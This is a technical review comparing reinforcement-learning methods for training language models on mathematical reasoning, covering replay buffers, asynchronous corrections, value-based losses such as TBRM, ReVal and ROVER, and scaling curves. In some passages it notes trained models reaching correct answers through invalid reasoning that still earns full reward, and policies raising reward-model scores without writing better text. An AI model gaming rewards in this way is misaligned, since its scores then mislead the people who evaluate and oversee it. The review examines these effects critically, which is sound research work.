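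RePO reportedly outperformed GRPO by 18.4 percentage points on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 2.0 on a 7-billion-parameter model and 4.1 on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, where it used 15% more computation. The largest gain is mostly due to a weak baseline. On that model, GRPO reached only 17.4% while Dr. GRPO reached 30.9%, and adding replay to Dr. GRPO improved its score by only 1.3 points. All of these runs used only 1,024 training problems, and reusing old responses may be especially helpful against overfitting when there are so few.

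When another team tested RePO on a different 1.5-billion-parameter model, it did slightly worse than GRPO, with 50.5% compared with 51.6%. That team, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Buffer Matters*, proposes BAPO, which fills each batch from three sources:

- new groups that contain both correct and wrong responses
- prompts that the model previously failed and now attempts again
- stored groups from the last three steps, if there is still room

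BAPO averaged 56.0% on mathematics with 733,000 generated responses. GRPO used 677,000, and DAPO reached 54.2% with 1.9 million.

Much of BAPO's gain seems to come from retrying hard prompts, which requires new responses. On an arithmetic puzzle, BAPO scored 60.3% and GRPO 49.4%. BAPO's score fell to 51.6% without the stored groups and to 47.8% without the retries. On geometry problems, both reduced versions did worse than GRPO. Old responses therefore helped only when combined with retries.

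A simple calculation by Tian and colleagues shows why a small share of old data can help even without a full correction. Let $v_{\mathrm{new}}$ and $v_{\mathrm{old}}$ be the variances of the gradient estimates from new and old responses, and let $\Delta$ be the bias of the old ones. If their errors are uncorrelated and old data have weight $a$, the expected squared error is at most

$$(1-a)^2\,v_{\mathrm{new}} + a^2\,\bigl(v_{\mathrm{old}} + \Delta^2\bigr).$$

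Increasing $a$ slightly from zero always lowers this bound. If the two variances and the squared bias are all equal, the best weight is 1/3, and the bound falls by a third. If the squared bias is ten times each variance, the best weight is 1/12, and the bound falls by only 8%.

ReFlow limits the share of old responses in each batch and gives them less weight. It processed responses up to 2.06 times as fast as other systems, with similar accuracy, though part of this gain came from allocating GPUs better. Reusing a fixed share of the previous step's responses without these precautions slowed learning.

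Other methods also limit the reuse of older responses. Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, keep every new response in the batch, add old ones with large advantages, and delete stored responses that are too old. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the standard way of selecting informative experiences fails for language models because the priorities go out of date, so it makes each priority decay with age.

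### Corrections for asynchronous training

A short delay can be harmless. Wan and colleagues found that GRPO was just as accurate when it updated the generating policy only every five steps. For longer delays, Huang and colleagues' method, VCPO, keeps the capped importance ratios but lowers the learning rate when the effective sample size falls. It also uses the baseline that minimises the variance of the weighted gradient.

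With responses up to ten updates old, VCPO reached 71.6% on MATH-500 in 93 GPU-hours, compared with 72.0% in 134 GPU-hours for synchronous training. On mathematics problems with tool use, a lag of only two updates cut the time from 420 to 169 GPU-hours at similar accuracy. Training remained stable at a lag of 128 updates, but Huang and colleagues found no further gain in speed beyond ten.

Clipping also has to account for differences in token age. *Stale but Stable* (2026) argues that a narrow fixed range limits learning on most tokens, while a wide one constrains the most outdated tokens too little, so it adapts the range to each token's staleness. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) describes M2PO, which instead removes outlying tokens until the average squared ratio in the batch falls below a threshold. In methods with a critic, the advantage estimates also go out of date. *COPC*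 (2026) corrects both the ratios and the advantages, and reports gains at a lag of 64 steps and training 1.7 times as fast as synchronous PPO.

### No comparison at the same age

| Method | Loss | Treatment of old data | Largest lag | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReVal | Squared residual | No ratios | 9 updates in the main experiments | GRPO without replay |
| OAPL | Squared residual | No ratios | About 400 updates | GRPO with a lag of at most 1; DeepCoder |
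| VCPO | Policy gradient | Capped ratios, smaller steps | 128 updates | Synchronous training; other corrections |
| COPC | Policy gradient with critic | Corrected ratios and advantages | 64 steps | Synchronous and asynchronous PPO |

OAPL provides the best evidence that a squared loss can learn from very old responses without importance ratios. VCPO shows that a policy gradient can also remain stable on responses more than a hundred updates old if it controls the variance. The experiments used different models and tasks, and none compared a squared loss with a well-corrected policy gradient at the same large lag. The value-based loss therefore has an advantage in principle, and in practice it is simpler because it has no ratios to cap or clip, but it is still unproven that it is safer.

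ReVal and OAPL also use only a value for the prompt. Without values for intermediate prefixes, they can't credit a good opening in a stored response that ends badly, as Q-learning can. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, suggests that huge vocabularies, sparse rewards and long responses make these prefix values hard to learn from old data.

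## What do direct comparisons on reasoning benchmarks show?

Value-based methods usually beat GRPO by about one to three percentage points in their developers' own tests. The exception is ROVER, which led GRPO by almost nine points on one model but by only about one point on a smaller one. Most of these leads are too small to show which method is better, and TBRM fell behind GRPO when another team tested it.

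### The main scores

The table gives average accuracy in percent, weighting each benchmark equally. The averages for TBRM's own test and for GN-IVO cover only mathematics. The other averages also include GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Method | Model | Untrained | PPO | GRPO | New method | Lead over GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBRM, own test | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 23.8 | 32.9 | 34.6 | 35.3 | +0.8 |
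| TBRM, own test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.8 | 41.9 | 44.1 | 45.4 | +1.3 |
| TBRM, ReVal team's test | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 34.7 | – | 43.4 | 42.3 | −1.1 |
| TBRM, ReVal team's test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.7 | – | 38.4 | 36.9 | −1.5 |
| ReVal | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 34.7 | – | 43.4 | 45.6 | +2.2 |
| ReVal | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.7 | – | 38.4 | 39.6 | +1.2 |
| ROVER | Qwen3-4B-Base | 20.3 | 32.9 | 35.3 | 36.5 | +1.2 |
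| ROVER | Qwen3-8B-Base | 28.8 | 38.2 | 39.7 | 48.4 | +8.7 |
| GN-IVO | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 14.4 | 13.8 | 17.8 | 19.8 | +2.0 |
| GN-IVO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.4 | 29.5 | 32.4 | 35.4 | +3.0 |

Benchmarks, prompts and sampling settings differ between papers, so scores are comparable only within one paper. PPO was at a disadvantage in the TBRM and GN-IVO experiments, where it generated one response per prompt and GRPO generated several.

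Even within a single paper, a value-based method's higher score may not come from learning values. When trained on new responses, all four methods make updates much like those of a policy gradient with a different baseline or different weights. A difference in scores can therefore also come from the learning rate, the number of updates or the number of responses per prompt.

### TBRM against PPO and GRPO

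Yuan and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-Math models on about 17,400 competition problems with integer answers, the set DAPO used. Training ran for 760 steps, with at most 2,048 tokens per response. PPO generated one response per prompt and GRPO generated four, so the researchers ran TBRM with one and with four.

With one response per prompt, TBRM beat PPO by 0.8 points on the smaller model and 0.9 on the larger. With four responses, it beat GRPO by 0.8 and 1.3 points. GRPO scored higher on AIME 2025 and OlympiadBench with the smaller model, although the paper describes TBRM as consistently better.

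TBRM's overall lead of 1.3 points depends on very few problems. AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 have 30 problems each, and AMC 2023 has 40. TBRM led on these three tests by 1.6, 2.4 and 1.6 points, or about 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6 of a problem. Together that is less than two problems out of 100, but it makes up about three quarters of the overall lead because every benchmark has equal weight. The two methods tied on the 500 problems of MATH-500.

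Chance alone could produce gaps of this size. Yuan and colleagues averaged 32 sampled answers to each AIME problem, which leaves a standard error of up to 1.5 points in each AIME 2024 score and up to 2.1 points in the difference between two scores. TBRM was ahead of GRPO for nearly all of training, so its lead probably isn't due to a lucky final checkpoint. But all the checkpoints come from the same run, and they don't report how much results vary between runs.

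TBRM's savings in memory and time are clearer than its gains in accuracy. With one response per prompt, it used a third less GPU memory than PPO and 22.5% less time. Each step was 3.1 times as fast as a GRPO step with four responses. Its average accuracy was only 0.8 points lower than GRPO's on the smaller model and 1.3 points lower on the larger.

Yuan and colleagues also include four solutions in which the trained model breaks up a problem, tries possibilities, checks its result or corrects itself. Two of them reach the right answer through invalid steps. In one, the model undercounts certain sets by one for each number it is looking for, then drops the correction this error introduced into its equation, so the two mistakes cancel. In the other, it concludes from $1/b^2 = -1$ that $b^2 = 1$. Both solutions would earn a full reward in training and count as correct on the benchmark.

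### ReVal, and a second test of TBRM

Wang and colleagues compared their method, ReVal, with GRPO and TBRM on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned to write long solutions by imitating DeepSeek-R1. They trained for 650 rounds on DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems, with eight responses per prompt and a limit of about 8,000 tokens.

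ReVal led GRPO by 2.2 points on the distilled model and 1.2 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. About half of the lead on Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes from GPQA, where ReVal scored 24.8% and GRPO 20.4%. GPQA questions normally have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Both scores are below that, which suggests that many responses contained no readable answer, and ReVal may have improved the format of the answers more than their scientific accuracy. On the six mathematics benchmarks, its lead was 0.7 points. ReVal also made a second update on stored responses in each round, which may explain part of its lead on both models.

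In the ReVal team's test, TBRM trailed GRPO by 1.1 points on the distilled model and 1.5 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. TBRM's developers also tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On the six mathematics benchmarks that both teams used, TBRM was 1.3 points ahead of GRPO in its developers' test and 1.6 points behind in the ReVal team's.

TBRM's overall deficit also depends on a small number of problems. Wang and colleagues used at most 100 problems from each benchmark and averaged the scores of 16 answers to each problem. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, TBRM trailed GRPO by 4.0 points on AIME 2024 and by 3.5 on Minerva Math, a set of university-level science problems. These gaps equal 1.2 problems out of 30 and 3.5 out of 100, and they account for nearly three quarters of the deficit. TBRM scored slightly higher than GRPO on MATH and OlympiadBench.

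### Why the two teams disagree

Several differences in the setup favoured TBRM in its developers' test and GRPO in the ReVal team's test.

| Setting | TBRM paper | ReVal paper |
|---|---|---|
| Training problems | DAPO's set | DeepScaleR |
| Responses per prompt | 1 or 4 | 8 |
| Token limit | 2,048 | About 8,000 |
| TBRM's learning rate | 0.0000025 in most runs | 0.000001 |
| TBRM's $\beta$ | 0.002 | Not given |
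| GRPO's settings | Mostly a library's recommended ones, with a KL penalty | No KL penalty, higher upper clip limit |

Differences in tuning are the most likely cause. Yuan and colleagues chose a learning rate for TBRM and lowered it slightly for one of their four TBRM runs, which suggests that they tried several. Their GRPO and PPO runs mostly followed the training library's recommended settings. Wang and colleagues appear to have used one learning rate for all methods. It was 40% of the rate Yuan and colleagues used for most of their TBRM runs, and training was also shorter, so TBRM may have learned less. Wang and colleagues' GRPO runs used DAPO's higher clip limit and a correction for differences between the generation and training software.

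Sampling more responses per prompt should help GRPO more than TBRM, because GRPO gets no signal from a group whose scores are all equal, while TBRM can learn from every response. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time, about a quarter of groups of four have equal scores, but only 6% of groups of eight do.

The token limit probably had little effect on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose average response in the ReVal experiments was well below either limit. It matters more for the distilled model, whose responses averaged about 5,000 tokens, longer than any that TBRM's developers tested.

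$\beta$ could matter for both ReVal and TBRM. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ReVal stalled with $\beta = 0.02$ unless the team periodically replaced the reference model. Wang and colleagues mention these replacements and the mean-subtracted scores only for ReVal. If TBRM ran with the same $\beta$ but without replacements, it could have stalled too.

The benchmark comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of ReVal's correction to TBRM's loss. On the distilled model, ReVal beat TBRM by 3.3 points, but it also replayed stored responses and made additional updates. The two papers' results are compatible if TBRM and GRPO perform about equally well and whichever is better tuned scores a point or two higher.

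### ROVER's large lead on one model

He and colleagues compared ROVER with PPO, GRPO, DAPO and REINFORCE++, another policy-gradient method without a critic. They trained Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on DeepScaleR. Their benchmarks included HMMT 2025, a difficult competition for secondary-school students run by Harvard and MIT students.

On the smaller model, ROVER averaged 36.5% and the best baseline, GRPO, averaged 35.3%. On the larger model, ROVER averaged 48.4% and the best baseline, DAPO, averaged 41.1%. ROVER beat every baseline on all seven benchmarks with the larger model. It led the next-best method by 5.3 points on MATH-500 and 7.4 points on OlympiadBench, which each have hundreds of problems, so the gap doesn't depend on a few competition problems.

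Puzzlingly, however, the baselines barely benefited from a larger model. When the model's size doubled, ROVER's AIME 2024 score rose from 17.6% to 30.6%, while GRPO's rose only from 16.4% to 16.8% and PPO's fell from 15.7% to 15.3%. He and colleagues attribute the weakness of standard methods to a loss of variety during training, but poor settings for the larger model could produce the same pattern. Plain PPO's scores on Qwen3-8B-Base differed by 11 points between the SP3O and TPPO experiments, more than ROVER's lead over DAPO.

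### Many attempts and many strategies

ROVER is designed to preserve several ways of solving a problem, so its evaluation also included pass@k, the share of problems solved by at least one of $k$ responses. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds with probability $1 - (1-p)^k$. A model that solves every problem 10% of the time therefore has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@256 of nearly 100%, while a model that always solves a third of the problems and never solves the rest scores 33% at every $k$.

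The policy-gradient baselines raised pass@1, but at large $k$ they fell below the untrained 8-billion-parameter model. DAPO fell below it beyond four attempts on AIME 2025 and beyond 32 on HMMT 2025. ROVER stayed above both the baselines and the untrained model. Its pass@256, averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, was 16.8 points higher than the best baseline's.

Pass@256 can also be raised by lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. A model that varies its wrong answers benefits more from luck than one that repeats the same wrong answer. Majority voting, which takes the most common answer, is less affected by luck. ROVER improved on the untrained model by this measure too, at every number of responses tested.

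To count strategies, He and colleagues took up to 32 correct responses to each AIME 2024 problem and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge which ones used the same approach. ROVER produced 17.6% more distinct strategies than the average baseline, the figure in the paper's abstract, but only 6.8% more than GRPO.

This count can include unsound reasoning because only the final answer has to be right. In the paper's main example, the task is to count the ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the rows and columns have given sums. The untrained model and GRPO each found two strategies, and ROVER found those and two more. One of the additional strategies wrongly limits the top-left digit to values from 5 to 9 and counts nine grids for each, which gives the correct total of 45. The digit can actually be anything from 0 to 8, and larger values allow fewer grids.

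Variety is easier to verify in Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. A program checks the whole equation, so a correct answer can't rest on hidden mistakes. He and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model that initially solved almost none of these puzzles and tested it on 1,024 of them. After about 400 steps, ROVER overtook GRPO and GRPO variants meant to preserve variety through a KL penalty or a higher clip limit. For one puzzle, ROVER found 17 different correct equations, while GRPO found three. This is better evidence of useful variety than the strategy counts, although Countdown is much simpler than competition mathematics.

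### GN-IVO's four additional problems

Choi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model from Meta, on the MATH problems. Their prompts contained worked examples, and the reward had one part for a correct answer and one for the required format. GN-IVO and GRPO used the same number of responses per prompt.

The scores come from one answer per problem, generated by always choosing the most likely token. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GN-IVO solved one more problem than GRPO on AMC 2023, one more on AIME 2024 and two more on AIME 2025. These four problems account for more than 80% of its three-point lead. On the Llama model, GN-IVO's lead comes mostly from solving three more AMC problems and one more AIME problem, while GRPO did better on OlympiadBench.

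The Llama results also show how unreliable such small counts are. After GRPO training, the model solved one AIME 2025 problem in a single attempt but none in three sampled attempts, even though three attempts should normally do better than one.

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GN-IVO averaged 45.8% over three attempts per problem, compared with 43.0% for RLOO and 40.8% for GRPO. GN-IVO's lead is therefore based on more than one set of answers, but the number of test problems is still small.

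The simplest baseline on Qwen2.5-Math-7B generated two responses to each problem and fine-tuned the model on the better one. It had the best single-attempt accuracy of the baselines, averaging 32.7%. RLOO and GRPO scored about the same, so the policy-gradient methods gained little from their larger groups.

The experiment is also an independent test of OREO, the value-based method with a separate value network. OREO averaged 30.3% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, two points below GRPO, and barely improved the Llama model. Choi and colleagues again attribute this to inaccurate values, but OREO also had less data for each update because it generated only one response per prompt.

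### How much was the model able to do already?

Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 31.6% on AMC 2023 in the TBRM paper, 43.6% in the ReVal paper and 52.5% in the GN-IVO paper. The model was the same, so the differences must come from prompts, sampling and scoring. These gaps are much larger than any difference between TBRM and GRPO.

The starting score also affects how much training appears to help. On the five benchmarks that the TBRM and GN-IVO papers share, GRPO raised the average from 17.5% to 37.0% in the TBRM paper and from 29.4% to 32.4% in the GN-IVO paper. The training data and settings also differed, but much of the gain in the TBRM experiments may have come from the model learning to present its answers properly.

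*Spurious Rewards* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math models improved on mathematics benchmarks even when trained with random rewards. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, so the improvement must come from something the model could already do. An improvement over Qwen2.5-Math before reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence that a method assigns credit well. A small lead over another method may show only that the leading method brings out existing abilities faster.

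This affects TBRM most, because its developers tested it only on Qwen2.5-Math. ReVal, ROVER and GN-IVO also did well on other models.

### Beyond mathematics

The tests of TBRM, ReVal, ROVER and GN-IVO used models of at most 8 billion parameters, and none involved programming or agents. On GPQA, which tests whether training on mathematics helps with other subjects, ROVER raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score from 9.7% to 39.5%, while PPO reached 39.4%. The starting score was far below chance, so much of the increase probably came from giving answers in a readable form. ROVER had a clearer advantage on the 8-billion-parameter model, scoring 50.2% compared with 46.6% for DAPO.

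Choi and colleagues found larger gains on writing tasks, where reward models score the text. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, GN-IVO averaged a reward of 3.37 for helpful and harmless responses, compared with 2.01 for GRPO. However, they trained each method three times and reported the best test score, which inflates all the scores and favours methods whose results vary more. A policy can also raise its reward-model score without writing better text, so these gains may not carry over to verifiable rewards.

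For programming, the best evidence is OAPL's result against DeepCoder. But DeepCoder used a different training recipe, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of OAPL's squared loss.

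## Why do policy-gradient methods remain dominant?

Policy gradients remain dominant partly because value-based methods that bootstrap from token to token are unreliable over long responses. Losses that compare a whole response with its final score, such as TBRM's, mostly avoid this problem, but they resemble policy gradients so closely that developers have little to gain from switching. Nobody has published measurements of how these losses scale, either.

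### What the laboratories use

Companies that release their models' weights publish the most detail about training. DeepSeek trained R1 with GRPO and lists GRPO again in its model card for V4, a 2026 model with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. Alibaba used GSPO for Qwen3, and MiniMax used CISPO for M1. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) start from a GRPO-like loss without a KL penalty, which they describe as in line with the reports on MiniMax-M1 and Mistral's Magistral.

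Reinforcement learning no longer always produces the final model directly. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a pipeline that first trains separate experts for domains such as mathematics and programming, then merges more than ten of them by on-policy distillation. During distillation, a single student model writes responses, and training reduces the KL divergence between the student's next-token probabilities and the experts'. *Kimi K3*, a set of independent notes on a later Moonshot AI model, reports that the model combines nine experts in the same way. DeepSeek's experts still learn their skills through a policy gradient.

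| Developer | Model | Reinforcement learning algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1, V4 | GRPO |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 | GSPO |
| MiniMax | M1 | CISPO |
| Mistral | Magistral | GRPO-like, without a KL penalty |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi k1.5, Kimi K2 | Squared loss on whole responses |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 | Clipped policy gradient |

Closed laboratories disclose much less. OpenAI said that it trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, but not which loss it used. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from o1 to o3, and a similar jump from xAI's Grok-3 to Grok-4, but these figures don't show which algorithm was used. The evidence that policy gradients dominate therefore comes from published training methods, and many of the strongest models are closed.

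### Moonshot's squared loss

Moonshot AI is the exception in the table. *Kimi k1.5* (2025) presented its squared loss as a form of policy optimisation, and the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) keeps it for a model with about a trillion parameters. For $G$ responses from the latest policy, K2's training minimises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\bigl(r_i - \bar r - \beta\rho_i\bigr)^2,$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's mean score and $\rho_i$ is the total log-ratio between the trained policy and the one that wrote the response.

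This loss is on the border between the two families. It has the same form as TBRM's residual, but a group mean replaces the soft value. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) shows that such losses are generally biased relative to the KL-regularised optimum. At that optimum, the loss equals the average of $(b^\star - b)^2$, where $b$ is the baseline in use and $b^\star$ is the soft value. In the two-token problem with $\beta = 1$, $b^\star$ is 0.620 and the mean score is 0.5, so the loss isn't zero at the optimum. The loss is minimised at a success rate of 71.4%, while the optimum's success rate is 73.1%. At $\beta = 0.1$ the two rates are 99.7% and 99.995%, so the bias hardly matters when the penalty is light.

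*Kimi K2.5* (2026) replaces this loss. Its training maximises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t}\Bigl[\mathrm{clip}(w_{i,t})\,(r_i - \bar r) - \beta\rho_{i,t}^2\Bigr],$$

where $N$ is the total number of tokens, $w_{i,t}$ is the importance ratio of a token and $\rho_{i,t}$ is its logarithm. The policy gradient ignores tokens whose log-ratio leaves a fixed range, whether the response was right or wrong.

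K2's and K2.5's losses are similar and differ mainly in their penalties. Up to constants, minimising K2's loss is the same as maximising $(r_i - \bar r)\rho_i - \tfrac{\beta}{2}\rho_i^2$. For small changes in the policy, the first term matches K2.5's, because the token log-ratios add up to $\rho_i$. K2's penalty squares the sum of the log-ratios, while K2.5's sums their squares. Suppose that in a response of 10,000 tokens, half of the log-ratios are +0.1 and half are −0.1. Their sum is zero, so K2's penalty is zero, but the sum of their squares is 100. K2's loss therefore allows large changes to individual tokens as long as they cancel out.

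This may be part of why Moonshot changed course. *Kimi K2.5* gives the related reason that differences between the generation and training software make responses more off-policy, and that clipping individual tokens limits the damage. It calls the clipping essential for stable training on long tasks with many tool calls. Even so, K2 shows that a squared loss on whole responses can train a very large model.

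### A pretrained model is already a policy

A pretrained language model assigns sensible probabilities to tokens before any reinforcement learning, so a policy gradient can improve it from the first update. Clavier and colleagues give this as one reason the field favoured policy-based methods. With plain Q-learning on logits, by contrast, the first updates change the model even when every reward is zero. Wang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning on language models provides far too little data to learn action values from scratch for a whole vocabulary when the reward comes only at the end.

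*Q-SFT* was an earlier attempt to solve this problem. It attributes the difficulty of scaling value-based methods to the need to make use of pretraining, work with billions of parameters and train on large datasets. It turns Q-learning into a modified form of supervised fine-tuning, in which token probabilities translate directly into action values. Training can then move from imitating text to learning values without a new output layer or reinitialised weights. The method is designed for data collected before training. *Q-SFT* tested it on tasks such as dialogue, robotic manipulation and navigation, which provide little evidence of how it would perform on long mathematical derivations.

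ShiQ and ReVal also avoid Q-learning's bad start, so the advantage of starting from a strong policy better explains why developers tried policy gradients first than why they still use them.

### Errors that build up over long responses

The best-known technical argument against Q-learning is that its errors accumulate over long horizons. In *Q-learning is not yet scalable* (2025), Seohong Park argues that it fails on problems of more than about 100 meaningful decisions. Q-learning computes its targets from its own estimates, so each estimate inherits the error of the estimate one step later and adds some of its own. If every step adds an error of 0.0001 in the same direction, the total after 10,000 tokens is 1, which is the entire range of possible values. More data doesn't remove this error, because the targets are wrong.

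Park supports the argument with the history of the field. On board games, AlphaGo and its successors used tree search and did not bootstrap. OpenAI's Dota 2 system used PPO, and reasoning models use policy gradients. This record fits the argument but could have other causes, such as how easily all of these systems could generate fresh data.

Park and collaborators also ran controlled experiments on simulated robots, with tasks such as moving cubes, solving puzzles and walking a humanoid through a maze. Some tasks required more than 1,000 steps. The agents learned from fixed datasets with up to a billion samples, about a thousand times the usual size. These datasets covered the tasks well enough to make them solvable. None of four standard methods solved every task, and their performance often levelled off far below the optimum. Larger models, longer training and other settings didn't help.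 Only shortening the horizon consistently helped, for instance by using targets several steps ahead or by splitting decisions into long-range and short-range levels.

The failures alone don't prove that bootstrapping was to blame, because two of the four methods failed without bootstrapping from step to step. One imitates the data, and the other is contrastive reinforcement learning, which Park elsewhere lists among methods that learn from complete outcomes. The success of shorter horizons is stronger evidence, since targets further ahead reduce the number of bootstrapped steps. With targets 100 tokens ahead, the 10,000-token response in the example above needs only 100 steps, and the error falls from 1 to 0.01.

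For language models, this is an argument against one-step Q-learning on tokens. DQO's results are consistent with it, since accuracy fell when the method relied more on its own estimates. But TBRM, ReVal, OAPL and Kimi K2's loss compare the whole response with the final score, so errors can't grow along a chain of estimates. They take Park's remedy to its limit by placing the target at the end of the response.

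Because this remedy uses only final scores, it loses Q-learning's ability to credit a good opening in a failed response. It also has to average over many responses, as a policy gradient does. The horizon problem thus pushes value-based methods towards designs that differ little from the policy gradients they are supposed to replace.

### A maximum over 100,000 tokens

Q-learning's target uses the highest value estimate among all possible next tokens, and the highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. Suppose every token at a prefix has a true value of 0.5 and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.01. With 18 actions, as in many Atari games, the highest estimate is on average 0.018 too high. With 100,000 tokens, it is about 0.044 too high. Bootstrapping carries this error back to the previous token's estimate, and taking the maximum there adds to it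 again. After twelve tokens, the estimate would exceed 1, the highest score a response can get.

A common remedy in other fields is to train two critics and use the lower estimate. Clavier and colleagues note that such methods can use up to five networks, which is impractical when each is a large language model.

The KL penalty also limits overestimation, because the log-sum-exp weights each token by its probability under the reference model. A token with a reference probability of one in a million can match all the others combined only if its estimate is higher by $\beta \log 10^6$. At $\beta = 0.1$, this gap is 1.38, which values between 0 and 1 cannot reach. At $\beta = 0.002$, it is 0.028, and with errors of the size above, about one token in 350 would exceed it by chance. Overestimation is therefore a serious problem for bootstrapped values under the very light penalties common in reasoning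 training.

Whole-response losses largely escape it. TBRM's only log-sum-exp is its baseline at the prompt, so no overestimate passes from token to token.

A large vocabulary isn't an obstacle in itself. In its distillation stage, *DeepSeek-V4* compares the student with the experts over all of the more than 100,000 tokens at every position. Using the sampled token's log-ratio as its advantage instead takes less computation, but it gives noisy gradients and often makes training unstable. Averaging over the whole vocabulary removes the noise from sampling a single token, and accurate action values would let a policy gradient do the same. But action values are hard to learn from one score per response, whereas the experts supply a probability for every token.

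### A small Bellman error can hide a bad policy

Minimising Bellman residuals doesn't directly maximise the score, and the two goals can conflict even when the data cover everything. For example, a model might open with A or B, after which the next 999 tokens are forced. A always leads to a correct answer and B to a wrong one. The following two sets of estimates show the conflict.

| Estimates | Sum of squared residuals, A | Sum of squared residuals, B | Square of summed residuals, A | Square of summed residuals, B | Choice |
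|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise gradually from 0 to 1 after A, fall gradually from 1 to 0 after B | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 | 1 | B |
| Exact, except that A gets 0.9 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | A |

With the first set, every residual is about 0.001, so the sum of the squares is tiny, yet the model ranks B higher and fails every time. With the second set, the total squared residual is five times as large, but the model always succeeds. Squaring the residuals penalizes one larger error more than a thousand small ones that together reverse the ranking.

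Adding the residuals before squaring them reveals the problem, because the small errors add up to 1. This is an argument for whole-response losses over token-level ones.

Theorists usually assume that such failures don't occur. The essay *An Incomplete Theory for RL* criticises the field for relying on completeness, which it calls an extremely strong assumption. Whole-response losses don't need this assumption when transitions are deterministic.

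Their loss can still be a poor guide to the quality of the policy. Early in training, when the log-ratios are small and the baseline fits the average score, TBRM's average loss for a prompt is about $p(1-p)/\beta^2$, where $p$ is the success rate. At $\beta = 0.002$, this is 22,500 whether the model succeeds 90% or 10% of the time. The gradient still points in the right direction, but a falling loss could mean that the model is getting better or worse, so developers have to watch the scores instead. GRPO's loss is equally uninformative because its advantages average zero within each group, so this isn't a reason to prefer GRPO.

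### Critics, memory and the group mean

Training a value network, or critic, takes a lot of memory. Training with Adam takes roughly 16 bytes per parameter, so a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 112 gigabytes before counting activations, and a critic of the same size doubles this. PPO's critic also has to be accurate to be worth the memory, but in Shan and colleagues' experiments, ordinary critics hardly improved with size.

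A large laboratory can work around memory limits. DeepSeek's distillation system uses more than ten expert models, each with potentially trillions of parameters, by keeping their weights in shared storage and loading them when needed. But those experts are frozen, while a critic needs updates throughout training and therefore requires more resources per parameter.

The group mean is a strong alternative because a baseline doesn't have to be precise. Using the mean of eight other responses to the same prompt instead of the exact success rate raises the average squared advantage by only one eighth. Grouping responses also takes almost no extra computation if the developer needs a large batch anyway. Khatri and colleagues varied the number of responses per prompt from 8 to 32 while keeping the total number of responses fixed, and the training curves were essentially unchanged.

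Neither argument applies to TBRM, ReVal or Kimi K2's loss, which have no critic. Squared losses can also use a group mean, as Kimi K2's does. Squared losses do need the reference model's log-probabilities, whereas many policy-gradient runs have dropped both the KL penalty and the reference model. If the reference is the policy that generated the responses, as in Kimi K2 and OAPL, storing one log-probability per token is enough.

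### Scaling curves exist only for policy gradients

Developers who plan an expensive training run want to know how a method will perform with far more compute than they can spend on tests. Khatri and colleagues studied this question in experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They found that accuracy on held-out problems follows an S-shaped curve,

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^{B}},$$

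where $C$ is the compute spent and $R_0$ is the initial accuracy. $A$ is the ceiling that accuracy approaches, $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ determines how steep the curve is. For stable methods, a curve fitted to the first half of a run predicted the second half well. One such run, with a model of 8 billion parameters, lasted 100,000 GPU-hours.

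A method that leads early can fall behind later. For example, two hypothetical methods could both start at an accuracy of 0.30 with $B = 2$. The first reaches half of its gain at 2,000 GPU-hours and has a ceiling of 0.52, while the second takes 4,000 GPU-hours to reach half of its gain but has a ceiling of 0.61.

| GPU-hours | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| 5,000 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
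| 16,000 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

Khatri and colleagues found that some training choices that looked better at first were later overtaken. For example, small batches looked better early on, but large batches reached a higher ceiling.

The ScaleRL recipe combines existing techniques around MiniMax's CISPO loss. In the first round of experiments, CISPO and GSPO had much higher ceilings than DAPO's loss. Once the other improvements were in place, switching back to DAPO's loss left the ceiling about the same and mainly made training less efficient, lowering $B$ from 2.01 to 1.77. The effect of a loss function therefore depends on the rest of the recipe.

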